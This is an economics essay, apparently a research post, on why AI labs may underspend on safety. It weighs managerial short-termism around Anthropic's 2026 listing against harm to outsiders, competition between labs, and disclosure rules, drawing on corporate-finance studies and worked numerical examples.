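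To check whether listed companies respond slowly because of short-termism or because their managers prefer a quiet life, Asker and colleagues tested a prediction that follows only from short-termism. Where share prices didn't react to earnings news, listed and private companies responded equally well to new opportunities. The more prices reacted, the less listed companies responded, while private companies' responses stayed the same. In Stein's model, cuts are also deeper where prices react more strongly to earnings (a higher α₀).

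But owners ran many of the private companies themselves, and most of the others probably had a few large owners who watched the managers closely. Being private protects a lab less if it keeps selling shares to new investors.

*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studies companies that are more like AI labs. It compares innovative companies that applied to list and went ahead with others that applied and then withdrew. A company might withdraw because its research was going badly, which would bias the comparison. Bernstein therefore used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each company applied, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

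Bernstein (2011), an early draft, found that listing made companies' research about 50% less novel over the next five years, judged by how often later patents cited theirs. The number of patents didn't change. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from other firms. Purchased patents made up more than a fifth of their portfolios over those five years.

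Bernstein couldn't rule out that inventors lost some of their drive once they could sell their shares. But research suffered less, and fewer inventors left, at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. Such chief executives are harder to remove, so pressure on managers was probably part of the cause. *Going Public* (2015) similarly argues that companies produce more innovations after listing but fewer breakthroughs.

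Studies disagree about whether listing reduces investment. *Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of US corporations and found that listed companies invested about as much in physical capital as similar private ones, and roughly 50% more in research relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), followed companies that changed status and found that research made up a larger share of their investment after they listed and a smaller share after they went private. Companies may list when they have a lot of research to pay for, but that wouldn't easily explain severe cuts afterwards.

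Gilje and Taillard (2016), in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, studied 74,670 natural gas projects and found that private companies responded less to new opportunities than listed ones did, the opposite of what Asker and colleagues had found. When a project needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company. AI labs also need enormous amounts of capital, so listing might relieve a shortage of money that would otherwise limit safety work.

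Bernstein's findings and those of Feldman and colleagues can both be right. A company could raise its research budget after listing and spend it on safer, more conventional projects. Investors would see the bigger budget but not the change in what it paid for. If an AI lab did the same, its total research spending would grow while its most speculative alignment work shrank, and the published total would look reassuring.

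### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so it doesn't need to sell its own shares. Stein thought that joining a research unit to a mature business could help or harm the research. The mature business supplies cash, so the unit depends less on new investors, which lowers π. But investors treat a mature company's earnings as a good guide to its future, so α₀ is higher than it would be for the unit alone. Managers may therefore take money from research to raise the company's earnings. Investors may also look only at the company's total profit, whereas they would examine the research budget of an independent unit.

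His example is Analog Devices, a chip maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in small technology companies. By the end of 1984, it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Analog often got the right to use their inventions, much as if it had done the research itself, but the companies' running costs didn't reduce its reported profit. In 1985, a change in accounting standards forced Analog to include those costs, which averaged 18% of its profits over the next three years. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then recovered to $6.1 million in 1987.

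Analog's in-house research kept growing, although it reduced reported profit in the same way as the outside ventures. The company may therefore have lost interest in outside ventures because they no longer had an accounting advantage, or because it had run out of good ones. Stein wanted a broader study to find out whether Analog was typical.

Amazon and Google now have much larger investments of this kind. According to Dina, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. An investor with a stake that size normally doesn't count the other company's research costs among its own expenses. If Stein is right, Google has less reason to begrudge Anthropic's alignment research than DeepMind's.

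Alphabet's cash should protect DeepMind to some extent. But Axios reported that Google announced plans in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI, so it still has some need to please investors. xAI is harder to judge because investors may value its owner, SpaceX, largely for what its rockets and satellites will earn many years from now. In that case, current earnings would have less influence on SpaceX's share price.

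### The listings of 2026

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June, a record that lasted until November, according to CBS News. Anthropic (2026) then announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, with the company selling 956 million and existing owners 24 million. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, their first day of trading. They closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), and the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

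Anthropic's long-run prospects can't have changed that much in two days. Noisy prices like these could lead a listed lab to gamble more. *Imperfect Financial Markets and Investment Inefficiencies* (Albagli, Hellwig and Tsyvinski, 2023) models owners who choose an investment and then sell some of their shares. Some traders buy for reasons unrelated to the company's value, so prices move more than the news justifies. If an investment might bring enormous gains but only limited losses, these exaggerated movements are mostly upward, and the shares' average price exceeds their average value. Owners who are about to sell therefore invest too much, even though traders can see how much they invest. Research that makes AI more capable looks like this kind of investment, since shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth.

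Existing owners sold less than 0.2% of Anthropic in the offering, but many can sell soon. MarketWatch reports that directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Owners can sell another 1.3 billion in four batches between December 15 and February 2, and a further 1.7 billion on the second full trading day after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Together, these shares equal about a quarter of the company.

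The manager in Stein's model also sells just after reporting earnings. Anthropic's insiders therefore have an unusually strong interest in the results for the last quarter of 2026. The effect on the lab's decisions depends on who sells, and some of the later shares belong to business partners, who don't decide how Anthropic uses its chips.

Two other things keep π down. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, which makes it hard for outsiders to remove them or force a takeover. The company also has a lot of cash. The shares it sold in the offering, including extra shares for the underwriters, raised about $92 billion before fees. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, more than three times that money and its earlier cash combined. Anthropic can pay the rest if revenue keeps growing fast. If growth disappoints,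 it may have to sell more shares when investors are least willing to buy them.

OpenAI has more freedom to choose when it lists. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman said the company wouldn't rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). EconoTimes now expects the listing in the first half of that year. OpenAI has less need to inflate its price artificially if it can wait for a good one, though it evidently cares about its valuation if it is holding out for $1 trillion.

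### What the models predict for a newly profitable, listed lab

A lab that becomes profitable and lists at about the same time should come under more pressure than either change would cause alone. Profits give investors earnings worth watching, which raises α₀, and a listing makes it easier for insiders to sell, which raises π. Stein's formula multiplies the two. With r still at 10%, a π of 0.01 and an α₀ of 0.27 give a hurdle rate of 14%. Raising only α₀ to 0.618 increases the hurdle rate to 18%, raising only π to 0.05 increases it to 31%, and raising both increases it to 52%. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either weight at an AI lab.

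Anthropic will also have public targets to meet. Dina reports that five analysts had already rated its shares a buy when trading began, with an average price target of about $116. Once analysts publish quarterly forecasts, the company could narrowly miss or narrowly meet them, and other companies in that position have cut research.

A lab's choice of what to cut should depend on what investors watch. As long as investors care most about revenue growth, managers gain by moving chips and researchers from alignment to products, even if total costs stay the same. If investors start to focus on profit margins, managers gain by cutting any cost, including compute for internal monitoring.

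| What to observe | Would support the models | Would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's use of chips and staff, week by week | It falls late in the quarter, especially before insiders can sell | It holds steady, even in quarters when growth disappoints |
| Delays to long-range safety projects | They cluster before results | They are equally common at other times |
| Alignment research after a listing | The lab publishes as much as before, but less of it is original, and senior researchers leave | Its originality holds up and researchers stay |
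| OpenAI's hidden safety work before it lists | Cuts deepen as the date approaches and ease if the company postpones again | The date makes no difference |
| A shift in investors' attention from growth to margins | Cuts spread to monitoring and other expensive safeguards | Safety budgets don't change |

A fall in safety's share of compute over several years would be weak evidence, because the share could shrink simply as the lab trains bigger models. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI while only one is listed would resemble Bernstein's method, but the comparison would cover just two companies, and OpenAI didn't delay its listing at random. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the month it was hoping to raise $30 billion, but everyone could see that sacrifice, and the signal-jamming models' predictions are about hidden work.

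The dates when insiders can sell offer a better test. Anthropic set the schedule before it knew which safety projects would look promising in any given week, much as companies set the vesting dates of executives' shares years in advance. There is no obvious reason for alignment research to need fewer chips just before those dates. If it regularly got fewer then and got them back afterwards, short-termism would be the most likely explanation. Anthropic's staff could check this from internal records of chip use, but outsiders can't check it from the one published week of data from July.

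## Is the shortfall short-termism, or harm that falls on others?

Even if every manager at an AI lab had to keep their shares for life, the lab would probably spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. Most of the harm would fall on people who own no part of the lab, so its owners have no financial reason to take that harm into account. For catastrophes, harm to outsiders is probably a much bigger cause of underspending than short-termism. Short-termism may matter more for smaller accidents that mainly hurt the lab itself.

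### Three levels of safety spending

An example with hypothetical numbers separates the effect of short-termism from the effect of harm that falls on others. Suppose a lab has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe if it spends nothing on safety, and that spending s billion dollars reduces the risk to 2% × e^(−s). The first billion cuts the risk to 0.74%, and each further billion cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. A catastrophe would cost the lab's owners $1 trillion and everyone together, owners included, $100 trillion.

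Patient owners want the smallest possible total of spending and their own expected loss. In billions of dollars, that total is

s + 1,000 × 0.02 × e^(−s) = s + 20e^(−s)

They stop spending when the last dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss, so 20e^(−s) = 1 and s = ln 20, or $3.0 billion. The loss to society is 100 times as large, so the same rule gives s = ln 2,000, or $7.6 billion.

A short-termist manager spends less than either. The manager in the worked example of Stein's model demanded a 52% return where patient owners would have accepted 10%, and so valued a future benefit at only about 73% of what the owners would (1.10/1.52). That manager would spend $2.7 billion.

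| Who decides | Loss they count | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-termist manager | 73% of $1 trillion | $2.7 billion | 0.138% | $138 billion |
| Patient owners | $1 trillion | $3.0 billion | 0.1% | $100 billion |
| Society | $100 trillion | $7.6 billion | 0.001% | $1 billion |

Short-termism explains $0.3 billion of the gap between the manager and society, and outside harm explains $4.6 billion. These amounts, in billions, are ln(1/0.73) and ln 100, so they would be equal only if the manager counted 1% of the owners' benefit instead of 73%. With the rest of Stein's example unchanged, the manager would have to be selling about 93% of their shares at today's price instead of 5%.

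The split between short-termism and harm to others stays the same if the initial risk or the owners' loss is somewhat larger or smaller, but it changes if safety spending is much less effective. If each dollar were a twentieth as effective, patient owners would spend nothing, while the best amount for society would be $92 billion. Short-termism would then explain none of the gap, because the manager would have no safety spending to cut.

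Short-termism looks more important if we measure harm instead of spending. The first dollars prevent the most harm, so the $0.3 billion that the manager leaves out adds $38 billion to the expected harm to everyone. But if the lab had to count the whole $100 trillion, the same manager would spend $7.3 billion, and the missing $0.3 billion would add only about $0.4 billion of expected harm. So short-termism adds far more expected harm when the lab doesn't have to count the harm to others.

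### Why a lab can't lose more than it is worth

A court could order the lab to pay for all the harm it caused, but a lab worth $1 trillion couldn't pay $100 trillion. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would leave them owing $100,000 the same as one that would leave them owing $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

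Shavell applies this to an electricity company with assets of $100 million that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The company may spend too little on safety, or build a plant that it wouldn't have built if it had to pay for all the damage. The owners of an AI lab could likewise spend too little on testing a dangerous model, or train a model that wouldn't be worth training if they bore the whole risk.

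The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. Suppose courts expected the lab to spend $7.6 billion on safety, and the lab's only loss from a catastrophe would be the damages it paid. If it spent $3.0 billion instead, its expected liability would be $1.0 billion, for a total cost of $4.0 billion, so it would choose to be negligent. It would comply only if it were worth about $37 trillion. Under strict liability, which makes a company pay however careful it was, the lab would spend the right amount only if it were worth $100 trillion.

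Even companies that could afford to pay for the harm they cause may escape most of the cost. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied DuPont, which used a toxic chemical called PFOA to make Teflon. In 1984, DuPont's executives learned that PFOA had entered the water supplies of nearby communities. An incinerator would have reduced the pollution at a total cost of about $19 million in 1984 money. DuPont didn't build one, and it doubled production. Shapira and Zingales conservatively estimated the harm to people's health at $369 million.

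DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in fines, settlements and related health programs, but most of that came between 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8%, the interest rate on safe government bills in 1984, the total was worth only about $100 million when DuPont made its decision. Leaving aside any damage to DuPont's reputation, doing without the incinerator made sense for long-term shareholders if the chance of having to pay was below 19%. Shapira and Zingales can't tell what chance the executives had in mind, but doubt it was above 19%.

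Roe (2022), in *What Is Stock Market Short-Termism?*, uses DuPont to argue that people often blame short-termism for harm that companies push onto others. DuPont was known for thinking long term, and a shareholder who held on throughout its six decades of pollution profited from that pollution. Roe accepts that the profits came early and the penalties late. But delay also helps a polluter avoid paying at all, which gives even a patient owner reason to ignore distant harm. The company may have closed by the time anyone sues, victims may struggle to prove what made them ill, or the legal deadline for suing may have passed.

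### Competition between labs

A lab that moves researchers and chips to safety work may also lose business to a rival. If each dollar the lab in the example spends on safety costs it another $2 in this way, patient owners would spend $1.9 billion on safety instead of $3.0 billion. If the rival serves the customers equally well, society loses nothing from the switch, and the best amount of safety spending for society is still $7.6 billion. Competition adds $1.1 billion to the gap, more than three times as much as short-termism does, and making owners more patient wouldn't remove that part.

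Gilson (2026) interviewed the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab reasons that the danger will exist whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it keeps racing.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition makes people less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired players and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often when they were falling behind. A lab's managers have far more at stake than these players did, which could make them more cautious or more desperate.

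Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard (the sum of monthly risks) by at least 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept the same delay for a reduction of 0.25 points.

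Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from ordinary discounting of later profits and 0.5 from each lab ignoring the losses it might cause the other two. The remaining 7.5 comes from the chance to win the market. The labs would still require 7.5 points if they didn't discount the future at all. The model leaves out harm to the public, so it understates the part of the problem that comes from harm to others.

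We can't treat these figures as measurements, because Gan assumed how fast the labs would race and then made competition strong enough to produce that speed. Competition was therefore bound to look important. The result also depends on which cause one removes first, because each cause makes the other worse. Removing competition first closes 91% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs already counted one another's losses, removing competition would close only 39% of it.

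More competitors may increase the pressure. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that once there are enough firms, they race to build artificial general intelligence even when building it has negative expected value. But in Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), competition leads some firms to release AI too early because they want an advantage, and others to wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' experience.

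### How much should society spend?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that US agencies place on preventing one death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year (about $85,000).

Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk that AI kills everyone after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and removing half of the removable part would take a full year's GDP. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people care about one future generation the size of today's population.

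Under some plausible assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is zero. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 0.6 years of GDP. Jones multiplies this by ten, the number of years available, and by one half, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. The result is 3. If it were below 1, even the first dollar wouldn't be worth spending, and a risk of 0.1% would reduce the result to 0.3.

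Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other main assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. The 65% and 33% figures depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probabilities that society should spend those amounts.

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The $310 billion is far more than the $7.6 billion in the illustrative example, mainly because the example assumes that safety spending works much better. In the example, the first billion dollars removes 63% of the risk, whereas in Jones's baseline, spending a full year of GDP removes 25%. If Jones's assumption is closer to the truth, patient owners of a $1 trillion lab who cared only about the value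 of their shares would spend nothing on preventing a catastrophe.

Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks, without special concern for the distant future. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 was 6% of research compute, though the two figures cover different things.

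### Where short-termism matters more

Short-termism can be the bigger cause when an accident would mostly hurt the company itself. Under the same kind of risk formula, a manager who counts only 73% of the benefit of safety spending reduces it more than harm to others does, provided that other people's losses are less than 38% of the company's own. Many ordinary security failures may be like this, because the lab itself pays for repairs, delays and lost customers.

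The Boeing 737 MAX crashes may also reflect short-termism. At $10 million a life, the 346 deaths come to about $3.5 billion, far less than the $19 billion that Boeing expected the crashes to cost it. By this crude measure, the company bore most of the cost, so harm to others doesn't easily explain why its managers rejected a backup system. They may have been short-termist or have badly underestimated the risk.

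Owners can also correct short-termism without a new law, by making managers hold shares for longer or giving voting control to people who don't plan to sell. But in the illustrative example, owners would gain only about $57 million, after paying for the extra safety work, from replacing the short-termist manager with a patient one, while everyone else's expected losses would fall by $37 billion. Owners might not bother if the new arrangements were troublesome or expensive.

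Owners might even prefer the short-term pressure, as boards do in Terry's model, although in an earlier version the pressure reduced the whole population's welfare by about 1%. Owners could also prefer cuts to alignment research if rivals and the public receive most of its benefits.

### Telling the causes apart

Labs with patient owners should spend much more on hidden safety work than other labs if short-termism is the main cause of the shortfall, but patience should make little difference if the main cause is harm that falls on others. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to resist some short-term pressure, but they also started the company partly to give alignment more attention. So if Anthropic spends more than its rivals, that may reflect its founders' concern for other people rather than their patience.

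Comparing the same lab's safety spending at different times would avoid some of this difficulty. Cuts just before insiders can sell shares would suggest short-termism. An increase after a new law makes labs pay for more of the harm they cause would suggest that the shortfall came from harm that falls on others. Cuts after a rival releases a better model would suggest competition, though this evidence is ambiguous because a rival's success can also make managers worry about their own share price.

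Another test is to compare different kinds of safety work at the same lab. Protecting a model from theft mainly benefits the lab, while preventing the model from helping criminals mainly benefits other people. If the benefits are equally slow and hard to see, a short-termist lab should neglect both kinds of work, but a patient lab that ignores harm to others should neglect only the second.

DuPont was more cautious about its employees than about people living nearby. Shapira and Zingales report that after a study of birth defects, the company quickly moved women of childbearing age out of the unit that used PFOA. It also set very low exposure limits for its employees. Yet the memo from the 1984 meeting contained no safe limit for people living nearby. This difference is hard to explain by the company's time horizon. It was easier for employees than for neighbors to find out about the danger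 and make DuPont pay.

Visible safety work can also help distinguish the two explanations. Signal jamming gives managers a reason to cut hidden work, but a lab that ignores harm to others might refuse to do visible work too. If labs neglect precautions that outsiders can easily check, signal jamming is an unlikely explanation.

### Which remedy fits which cause

Longer share-holding periods and patient voting control address short-termism but do little about harm to others. Roe gives the example of a bank whose executives take a gamble that usually earns them $1 million a year but occasionally costs the economy $1 trillion. Making them keep their shares for longer wouldn't stop them, because other people would still bear nearly all of the loss. Roe cites evidence that banks did better in the 2008 financial crisis if they paid executives partly in claims such as fixed pensions, which lose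 value when a bank fails but don't grow with its profits. AI labs could try something similar, although executives could still lose no more than their own money.

Liability can make a lab take harm to others into account, up to the amount it can pay. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties may give companies more reason to hide evidence. They also suggest rewarding insiders who reveal wrongdoing and changing the interest that courts add to damages so that companies gain less from delay.

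Shavell considers compulsory insurance for harm larger than a company's assets. Companies have little reason to buy enough liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a debt of $100,000 spends seven-tenths of the premium on covering the $70,000 they could never have paid. But compulsory insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise it may make them less careful, since they no longer risk their own assets.

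*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for requiring leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes. Insurers would enforce minimum safety measures and, unlike competing labs, don't have to choose between safety and other research. But no insurer could pay a $100 trillion claim, and insurers might find it as hard as shareholders do to see how much alignment research a lab is doing.

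Governments could instead set safety rules directly, which would work even if a lab had no assets. Shavell notes that the quality of such rules is limited by the regulator's ability to design them. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that labs use for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make chips for safety experiments more expensive, so it wouldn't by itself encourage a lab to use a larger share of its chips for safety. But the revenue could pay for research that labs have little reason to fund.

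Competition is a reason for a rule that binds every lab, since a lab that slows down alone may lose business. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which argues for joint safety research, notes that OpenAI's charter states the company's concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

A rule about safety spending alone might not be enough. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its compute, the labs took compute from customers to race faster. The risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, but it fell to 4% when a common rule also limited their speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to reduce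 some risks without slowing the race.

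## Would making safety spending visible solve the problem?

Publishing a lab's safety spending would make it hard to cut the total quietly, but the lab could still spend the money on the wrong work. Publication would also deter cuts only if someone who saw the figure fall had a reason to object.

Investors in Stein's model have a reason to object when managers cut good projects, so managers stop once investors can see the cuts and know what they will cost. Honest managers would willingly publish audited spending figures, and investors would then suspect companies that didn't publish them.

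Yet no other large lab appears to have followed Anthropic in publishing safety's share of its research compute. Labs have secrets to protect, and a low figure could be embarrassing. Investors may also not care much, since most of the benefit of alignment research may go to other people. If they learned that a lab had halved its alignment research, they might even bid up its shares. In the earlier example of a lab that could cause a catastrophe, perfect visibility would close only $0.3 billion of the $4.9 billion gap between what the short-termist manager spends on safety and what would be best for society.

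Spending might rise further because, as Bebchuk and Stole argued, managers overspend when investors can see a budget but can't judge its quality. Normally this wastes the owners' money. At an AI lab, however, spending more on safety than the owners would like could bring the total closer to what society needs, provided investors see a big safety budget as a sign of strength and the extra money buys useful research.

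### Figures that crowd out what nobody can measure

Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, distinguish hard information, such as earnings, which a company can prove, from soft information, such as the quality of its culture, which it can't. Publishing more hard figures gives investors more information overall and makes it cheaper to raise money, but it also gives managers a reason to improve those figures at the expense of everything else.

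In their model, a strong company can make an intangible investment that raises its long-run value but also raises the chance of poor earnings this year. Weak companies always report poor earnings, so a strong company that invests may look weak.

In a simplified example, half of all companies are strong and worth $100 million, and the rest are worth $60 million. A strong company that makes a fraction λ of the full investment adds $10λ million to its value and has a 0.5λ² probability of poor earnings. The manager gives equal weight to the share price and the company's true value.

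If the company never publishes its earnings, the price can't react to them and the manager invests in full. If it always publishes them, good earnings prove that it is strong, while poor earnings lead investors to think it is probably weak. The gap between the two prices, in millions of dollars, is

D = (40 + 10λ)/(1 + 0.5λ²)

The manager stops investing when raising λ further would reduce the average price by as much as it would increase the true value, which happens when 10 = λD. This gives λ = 0.24, so the manager makes about a quarter of the investment and gives up $7.6 million of value, because poor earnings would lower the share price by about $41 million.

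Such a company might do better to promise that it will publish little. Edmans and colleagues found that it couldn't keep the promise, because a manager with good earnings would publish them anyway. Investors would then treat silence as bad news, so every company would publish. A legal limit on disclosure could therefore make companies more valuable. But the best limit would differ from one company to another, and regulators might have aims other than raising companies' value.

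This is an argument against publishing more earnings figures, but it applies less clearly to safety budgets, because investing makes earnings look worse and a published budget look better. A similar problem still arises in how the budget is spent, since compute is easier to count than good judgment. If outsiders judged a lab by safety's share of its compute, the lab would have a reason to prefer an experiment that uses 10,000 chips to six researchers with a whiteboard, even if the researchers were more likely to find the flaw in the lab's methods.

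Managers in the model invest efficiently if investors learn both the hard and the soft information, or neither. Publishing the share of compute a lab spends on safety, without any judgment of the research, would give investors only the hard information, so neither case applies.

### How often companies report

More frequent reporting can also make managers focus more on the short term. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues, 2012, an early version of a 2014 article) compares companies that report after each of two periods with companies that report only after the second.

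Suppose a manager can spend $10 million on a quick project or a slow one, and investors can't see which one the manager chose. In good conditions, the quick project brings in $8 million in the first half of the year and $4 million in the second, while the slow one brings in $4 million and then $11 million. In bad conditions, the quick project brings in $4 million and then $2 million, while the slow one brings in $2 million and then $5 million. The slow project brings in more over the year in either case.

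If investors expect the quick project, they take first-half income of $4 million as a sign of bad conditions. They then expect a total of $6 million, when the slow project will bring in $15 million. Shareholders who have to sell at midyear would lose heavily, so a manager who looks after them chooses the quick project. If the company reported only once a year, investors would have no first-half income to misread.

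As in Bebchuk and Levit's model, impatient shareholders wouldn't cause the problem on their own if investors could see what the manager had chosen. Frequent reports also have a benefit, because they discourage investment when managers have private reasons to expect bad conditions.

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam tested this with data on US companies from 1950 to 1970 in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (2017 draft, published in 2018). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already reported quarterly at the exchange's request. Kraft and colleagues could therefore compare companies that had to start reporting more often with similar companies whose reporting frequency stayed the same. They had 545 cases where a regulator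 or an exchange had forced the increase.

After the change, annual investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machines fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets relative to the comparison group, and it stayed lower for at least five years. The companies' productivity and sales growth also fell. If managers had been cutting waste because investors were watching them more closely, productivity should have risen. The drop in investment came mainly from industries where new equipment takes a long time to pay off.

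This is strong evidence about reporting frequency, but it doesn't concern hidden spending. Kraft and colleagues couldn't get good enough data on research, and they measured investment in fixed assets, which Stein expected managers to spare from cuts. Their results fit Gigler and colleagues' theory of early misjudgment better than they fit signal jamming.

European evidence is weaker. Kraft and colleagues describe a study that found no fall in investment after the European Union began to require quarterly statements in the 2000s. But 94% of the British companies newly required to publish these statements left out quarterly sales and earnings, so investors got few new figures. Britain dropped the requirement in 2014. According to Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*, fewer than 10% of companies stopped issuing quarterly reports afterward, and a 2017 study found no significant increase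 in investment. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment, frequent reports made participants only modestly more short-termist and didn't stop them from overinvesting.

The United States may soon provide a better test. In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace quarterly reports with half-yearly ones on a new Form 10-S (SEC, *Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). The public had until July 6 to comment (Mondaq, *Form 10-Q May Become Optional*). In October, Zach reported that no federal rule proposal had ever drawn so much opposition (*US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*, 2026).

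Academics disagree about the SEC's proposal to replace quarterly reporting. A group of accounting researchers supported making half-yearly reports optional rather than mandatory (*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Four Wharton professors argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in late November.

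If the SEC lets companies report every six months instead of every quarter, a listed lab could gain less from briefly delaying safety spending. Postponing a $10 million alignment experiment from March to April improves the first quarter's results but doesn't affect a report covering January to June. Cancelling the experiment would still improve the half-year's profit. If American companies behave like British ones, most will also keep reporting every quarter.

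The theory gives some reason to publish inputs, such as safety's share of compute, often and profits less often. Early profits are a poor guide to how a slow project will turn out, but this week's safety compute is a good guide to how much compute safety received this week. A lab that published the share only once a year could cut it for months and restore it before the measurement.

### Mine safety in financial reports

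The closest real-world test comes from US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, requires listed companies that own mines to include safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. They must also notify the SEC separately whenever inspectors issue an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious hazard. This information was already on the mine safety regulator's website, so *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) could study the effect of putting public information where investors would see it.

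They compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with mines whose owners didn't. At the mines affected by the law, safety citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. A company could underreport injuries, but government inspectors write the citations. The lower productivity also suggests that the mines changed how they worked, since taking more care slows production.

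Investors' reactions help explain why. When a company reported a citation to the SEC as well as on the regulator's website, its shares typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more. After an imminent danger order, mutual funds' ownership of the company fell more than twice as much if it filed a notice with the SEC. Managers of socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly.

The 13% fall in injuries is about the same size as the 12% gap Caskey and Ozel found between companies that just met earnings forecasts and others. The studies cover different industries, but they suggest that disclosure can affect injuries as much as earnings pressure does.

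The same success is less likely at AI labs. Mine injuries are common enough to count, and inspectors visit mines and apply detailed rules, but nobody inspects alignment research this way. The law also required mining companies to publish injuries and citations rather than safety budgets, so managers were free to find the cheapest way to make their mines safer. A lab that had to publish its safety spending would have a reason to spend more, whether or not the money made its models safer.

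US rules on cybersecurity cover risks closer to those of an AI lab. Since December 2023, most listed companies have had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. They must also describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk, but they don't have to disclose what they spend on it. The rules are too recent to provide much evidence about rare attacks.

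State laws that require companies to notify people when their personal data is stolen have a longer record. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, found that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending these notices, but people who were notified could also protect themselves, so we can't tell from this result whether security budgets rose.

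### What AI laws make labs disclose

None of the three main sets of rules for leading AI labs makes them publish what they spend on safety.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | What large labs must disclose | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Nothing |
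| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A public safety framework, and serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Nothing |
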